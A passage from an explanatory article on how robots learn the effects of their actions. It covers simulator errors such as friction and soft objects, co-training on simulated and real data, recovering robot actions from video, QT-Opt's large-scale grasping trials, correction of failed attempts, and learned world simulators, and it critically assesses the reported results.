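The last factor, p(w | o, a), introduces the confounding, because a hard push by this person is a sign of a full cup. If a coin toss chooses the push instead, the push doesn't depend on the weight, so p(w | o, a) is the same for both pushes and the formula gives the interventional prediction p(o′ | o, do(a)).

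Some actions can be more likely than others, as long as the choice depends only on things the recording contains and every action has some chance of being chosen. Random choice gives only the average effect of an action over cups of unknown weight, so a model still could not tell how far a particular cup will slide.

### What a simulator gets right and wrong

A program issues every command in a simulator, so the action labels are exact and include the forces that cameras miss. The program can also return a scene to the same state and try another action, as the Stanford group did with 16 sequences of actions. A simulated crash uses only computing time, which is why ReSim simulated its unsafe driving.

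The effects of those actions are only as accurate as the simulator. It uses objects' shapes, masses and friction to calculate the forces between them, and updates their motion in small time steps. Errors matter most at contact, because the force between two hard objects goes from zero to large within a fraction of a millimetre, so a small error in the shape of a cup can determine whether a finger touches it.

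A small error in a simulator's friction coefficient can change whether a grasp succeeds. A gripper with two fingers holds a cup if 2 × μ × N is at least the cup's weight, where μ is the friction coefficient and N is the force of each finger. A 300-gram cup weighs about 2.9 newtons. If the simulator assumes μ = 0.5, fingers pressing with 3.3 newtons each can support 3.3 newtons, so they hold the cup. If the real value is 0.4, the same fingers can support only 2.6 newtons and the cup falls.

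One remedy, called domain randomisation, is to vary such quantities during training. A policy that has to succeed for every μ from 0.3 to 0.7 would learn to press with at least 4.9 newtons. That force works for a sturdy cup but might crush a paper one.

Soft objects are even harder to simulate. Six numbers give the position and rotation of a rigid cup, but a towel can fold in so many ways that describing its shape takes thousands of points. Its behaviour also depends on its stiffness and the friction between its layers, which few people measure.

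Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, tested which simulator errors matter most when a robot learns to push a T-shaped block to a target position. They used a second simulator, with different physics and lighting, in place of the real world so that they could control the differences between the two precisely. Removing the difference in physics improved the policy by 15.5%. Shifting the colours of objects did comparatively little harm. Wei and colleagues expect accurate physics to matter less for tasks in which the robot holds an object firmly.

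Making the two simulators look identical slightly reduced success, because the policy could no longer tell which simulator it was in and the same push had different effects in each. Adding a label that named the simulator restored performance. Open X-Embodiment has a similar problem, since the same seven-number action can produce different motions in different laboratories.

### Mixing simulated and real data

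In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled study of six real tasks. A Franka arm moved objects around a kitchen and closed a cabinet door, and a GR-1 humanoid handled cups and milk cartons at a table. The arm had 50 real demonstrations per task, and the humanoid had 20.

The researchers added two sets of simulated demonstrations. The first used existing simulations of kitchen tasks, with 60,000 demonstrations for the arm and 10,000 for the humanoid. Three of the arm's simulated tasks corresponded to its real ones, but with a wider range of objects and different starting positions for the robot. For the second set, they built "digital cousins" of the six tasks, with the same kinds of objects and similar camera views but no exact copies. People performed each simulated task between 10 and 100 times. Software then cut these recordings into pieces,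 shifted the pieces to fit new object positions and joined them into 1,000 or 10,000 new demonstrations per task.

| Training data | Average success on the six real tasks |
|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 45.3% |
| Real and existing simulations | 76.8% |
| Real and digital cousins | 81.1% |
| All three | 83.2% |

Using all the simulated data raised average success by 37.9 percentage points. Much of that gain came from the cabinet door task, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the average gain is still about 27 points.

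The researchers tested the mixing ratio on one humanoid task with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations. The policy did best when 99% of its training examples came from simulation, and worse with an even mixture. Success fell from 95% to as low as 60% when the simulated share rose to 99.5% and 99.9%. The best ratio was close to the roughly 98% that would result from simply pooling all the demonstrations. The right ratio for another dataset could be quite different. *HyperSim* (2026) also describes a simulated share just below 100%, for a case with far more simulated than real data.

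Wei's group likewise found that success dropped sharply as the share of real data approached zero. With 10 real demonstrations of the pushing task, adding simulated data raised success from 2 in 20 attempts to 14 in 20. With 50, it raised success from 10 in 20 to 19 in 20. With 150, the policy succeeded every time without simulated data.

Simulated data also had diminishing returns. In the tests with two simulators, doubling the simulated demonstrations cut the error in the policy's actions by about 18%, while doubling the demonstrations from the simulator that stood in for the real world cut it by about 33%. Wei and colleagues found that a policy on the real robot relied mostly on real demonstrations and used simulated ones in situations the real ones didn't cover. Once the simulated data cover those situations, adding more helps little.

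Some developers report success with simulated data alone. *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026), from AgiBot, presents more than 10,000 hours of simulated recordings that can replace real ones "under controlled conditions". Policies trained only on data from NVIDIA's *SimFoundry* also worked on real robots, though adding a little real data improved them.

These studies tested policies trained mostly on successful demonstrations. They show that simulation can supply more objects, positions and scenes, but they provide less evidence about its most important advantage for learning cause and effect, the freedom to try actions that no demonstrator would take.

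### Turning a real scene into a simulation

Building a simulation by hand for every kitchen or warehouse would be slow. World Labs, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, wants to automate the work with technology from SceniX, a simulation company it acquired in July 2026. According to World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), the system records the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task, then reconstructs them as an interactive scene. Software varies the lighting, clutter, object positions, physical properties and camera angle to produce thousands of versions of the scene.

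The company acknowledges that the shape, weight and friction of objects may be uncertain, and that simple models don't fully capture how cables and packaging bend, so it uses different modelling techniques for different tasks. In one check, two real arms and their simulated copies carried out the same sequence of commands to pack a box, without corrections, and the objects moved in closely matching ways. This is a good test of a simulator because it holds the actions fixed, but a match on one box is little evidence that the simulator models cables accurately.

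World Labs says its robots learned complex tasks with "zero real-world training data". The policies were trained without real data, but the system needs recordings of the real task to build the simulation. World Labs also claims to be the first to transfer policies trained entirely in simulation across different robots and tasks. This is hard to assess, since *Genie Sim 3.0* had reported transfer without real training data six months earlier.

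### Finding the missing actions in a simulator

A simulator can also recover actions from ordinary video. Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues (2026), in *Do as I Do*, start with a video of a person using an object, such as a whisk, and work out what a robot hand would have to do to move the object in the same way:

1. Vision models estimate the 3D shape of the object and follow the positions of the hand and object through the video.
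2. A physics simulator places a 22-joint robot hand and the object in the starting position.
3. A program tries many slightly different sequences of commands in the simulator and favours those that keep the hand and object close to their paths in the video.
4. It repeats this with smaller and smaller variations until it settles on one sequence.

V-JEPA 2's planner searches for actions in a similar way, but it predicts their effects with a learned model instead of physical equations. The resulting commands need only reproduce the object's movement, not the person's actions, as Karcini's group recommends.

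The estimated positions are often wrong, so the researchers added three features to the search. The simulator holds the object still at the start while the hand finds a better grip. It applies small random forces, so the search avoids grips that would fail if slightly disturbed. It also penalises sequences in which the hand misses the moment of picking up or putting down the object. On 655 reconstructed movements, these features raised the success rate from 25% to 71%, and the first accounted for most of the gain.

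A movement counted as a success if the object stayed, on average, within 10 cm and about 29 degrees of its intended path. That is a loose standard for a cup, which is itself about 10 cm wide. The average error was 5 cm. The researchers also ran ten of the movements, including pouring, hammering and stirring, on real robot hands after manually aligning the starting position. This shows that some of the recovered actions work outside the simulator, but not how many would.

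Little web video is suitable. Only 83 (about 4%) of 2,000 sampled ten-second clips passed the researchers' checks, even though the clips came from a collection already filtered for hands touching objects. The method also assumes rigid objects and considers only the hand and the object, so it cannot account for obstacles.

The video doesn't show grip force, so the force in the recovered actions comes from the simulator. If the simulator's friction is wrong, the force in the labels will be wrong too. *DexCast* (2026) criticizes some related methods for only replaying the simulated movement on a robot. A robot that does this cannot respond when the object slips.

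### QT-Opt: 580,000 grasps

A robot that practises on real objects doesn't need a simulation of the physics. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic example, a Google project in which seven robot arms spent four months picking objects out of bins. They made 580,000 attempts over about 800 robot-hours, more than twice as many hours as DROID contains, and nobody had to steer the arms.

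Completely random movements would almost never have lifted anything. As a practical compromise between random movements and demonstrations, the arms began with a simple program that chose movements at random but favoured sensible ones. It succeeded in 15% to 30% of attempts.

The robots also labelled the outcomes. After each attempt, the arm dropped whatever it held, and software compared pictures of the bin to see whether an object had appeared. The model learned a function Q that estimates how good it is to make movement a in situation o:

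Q(o, a) = r + γ × max Q(o′, a′)

Here r is 1 if the attempt ends with an object in the air, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The second term is the value of the best movement available in the next situation, so the model can learn that pushing two blocks apart now makes a grasp possible later. To choose a movement, the robot scores 64 candidates, draws 64 more that resemble the best six, and picks the best.

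After training on the 580,000 attempts, the system lifted unfamiliar objects 87% of the time. It then practised with its own latest policy and reached 96% after 28,000 more attempts. An earlier method had reached 78% with 900,000 attempts. Kalashnikov and colleagues think the extra practice corrected cases in which the model overestimated a movement's chance of success. When the robot tries such a movement and fails, the result can be used to correct the estimate.

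The Q-function predicts only whether a grasp will succeed, so it is not a general dynamics model. To stack the objects, a robot would need new trials or at least a new reward.

### Correcting a robot's own failures

A failed attempt shows what went wrong but not what would have worked. In the latest version of their paper on dynamics models learned from human video, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, explain how their method fills in the missing answer. They call it Dynamics-Guided Action Correction. For each moment of a failed attempt, it does the following:

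1. It searches successful attempts for moments at a similar stage of the task and picks the one that looks most alike. If even the best match is too different, it proposes no correction.
2. The policy proposes several new movements, each a blend of what it would do now and what it would do in the matching situation.
3. The dynamics model predicts the result of each movement, and the value model, which estimates how close a scene is to success, picks the best. That movement replaces the failed one in the training data.

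The blending matters because the policy alone would probably repeat its mistake, while a copied movement might not fit the present scene. If v is the direction in which the policy adjusts a movement as it builds it up from random numbers, the method uses:

v = v(now) + w × [v(match) − v(now)]

The weight w is a random number between 0.1 and 1, which makes the proposals differ from one another.

| Data | Amount | Use |
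|---|---|---|
| Human video | About 1 million samples | Pretraining all three models |
| Robot's own trials, not tied to a task | About 400, in three hours | Adapting the dynamics and value models |
| Teleoperated demonstrations | 25 per task | Training the first policy |
| Robot's attempts at the task | 40 per task, in two rounds | Finding and correcting failures |

The rise from 40% to 81% covers seven tasks. On the five that a mobile robot performed, the success rate increased from 41.3% to 76.0% after the first round and 85.3% after the second. Training on the same attempts without the corrections raised it to 62.7%, so the corrections account for about half of the total gain.

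In the most convincing test, the researchers put the robot and the objects back into 30 failed situations and tried movements that the models had ranked differently. The robot recovered 19 times with the highest-ranked movements, 10 times with the middle-ranked ones and once with the lowest-ranked ones. Because the movements started from the same situations, the difference comes from the choice of movement. This is direct evidence on a real robot that the models can rank the consequences of different actions, although it doesn't show how accurate each predicted scene is.

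Every kind of data contributed. Final success was 52.0% without human video, 65.3% without the 400 general trials, and 61.3% when an equal amount of DROID data replaced the human video. The human videos may have helped more than the DROID data because they show more kinds of objects and rooms, but the two collections also differ in camera angle and in the actions they contain, so the comparison doesn't establish why.

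The method repairs small mistakes best. The researchers examined 37 failed attempts, and the method produced corrections for all 14 that were close to a successful path and for 10 of the 15 with larger errors. The models don't reliably detect when an effect cannot be undone. In the other eight attempts, the scene had changed so much that success was no longer possible, yet the method still produced corrections for three of them, which made up about 7% of all corrections.

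### What practice on hardware costs

Objects have to be put back after each robot trial. Robots can practise grasping unattended because a dropped object falls back into the bin, and Kalashnikov's robots ran through nights and weekends. Chen's tasks, such as putting socks in a drawer, needed a person to reset the scene and record whether each attempt had succeeded. Trials also require recovery from failures and maintenance, according to World Labs, and each one wears down motors and cables.

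Random joint commands could drive an arm into the table or a person, so researchers restrict what the robot may try. In Chen's general trials, software chose where to touch an object and steered the gripper there without collisions. About 73% of these trials succeeded, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the trials cover mainly simple contacts. Restricting the robot's actions also removes collisions that a dynamics model could learn from.

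Success also narrows the range of movements a robot tries. Kalashnikov's robots switched to the learned policy once it succeeded half the time, and were then less likely to try movements that looked unpromising. Rare effects take many trials to observe in any case. If a certain push tips a cup over once in 200 attempts, a robot needs about 600 pushes for a 95% chance of seeing the cup tip. At the pace of Chen's general trials, those pushes would take about four and a half hours, for one kind of cup and one kind of push.

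### Can a learned simulator show something new?

People can practise inside a dynamics model instead of on the robot if the model is good enough. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), Wang, Syed and colleagues trained one for each of six real tasks, including sweeping up a pile of small pieces and threading a rope through clips. For each task, one person made 600 recordings as training data by moving the robot around playfully for about six hours. The model predicts each new picture from earlier pictures and the commands, 15 times a second on one consumer graphics card.

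To produce a demonstration, a person holds a control device and watches a screen, where the model generates pictures of the gripper closing on a mug without a real mug on the table. The computer stores the person's commands with the pictures, so every recording has action labels.

The researchers trained policies on 100 demonstrations per task, either real or generated, and tested them on real robots. The scores are averages over four tasks.

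| Policy | Trained on generated data | Trained on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

For the first two policies, generated demonstrations worked about as well as real ones. The third policy did better with real data, and its score tended to rise with the share of real data. With ten attempts per task, small differences could easily be due to chance, but a 16-point gap is less likely to be.

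The experiment didn't save robot time. The model's training data took six hours to record, while real demonstrations of a task would have taken about one hour at the same pace, 100 recordings an hour. The method is worthwhile only if people then generate many more demonstrations or use the model to test policies. Scores inside the model correlated closely with real scores, at 0.85 to 0.99 on four tasks, though they were slightly too high on three of them.

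Generated data can contain sequences of actions that the original recordings lack. A person can combine a push and a grasp in an order that nobody recorded, and can show how to finish a task that the playful recordings never completed. This adds information about which actions are useful but not about physics, because the model learned to predict the effects of actions from those same recordings.

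Suppose the playful recordings contain only slow pushes, and no cup ever tips over. If a person in the learned simulator then pushes a cup fast, the model may show it sliding upright, because cups always did so in its training data. A policy trained on the result would learn that fast pushes are safe, and generating more pushes would repeat the error. A physics simulator could show the cup tipping, since its equations apply at any speed, although with the wrong friction the cup might tip at the wrong moment.

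A learned model can sometimes extrapolate correctly, but the experiments with simulated balls give little reason to rely on this. More varied training video would help if it showed cups tipping over, but the model would then again be learning the effect from a recording rather than extrapolating.

Wang and colleagues compared scores inside the model with real scores from starting positions similar to those the model had trained on, so their results don't address this question. A direct test would leave fast pushes out of the recordings, generate demonstrations that include them, and then try the same pushes on the real robot.
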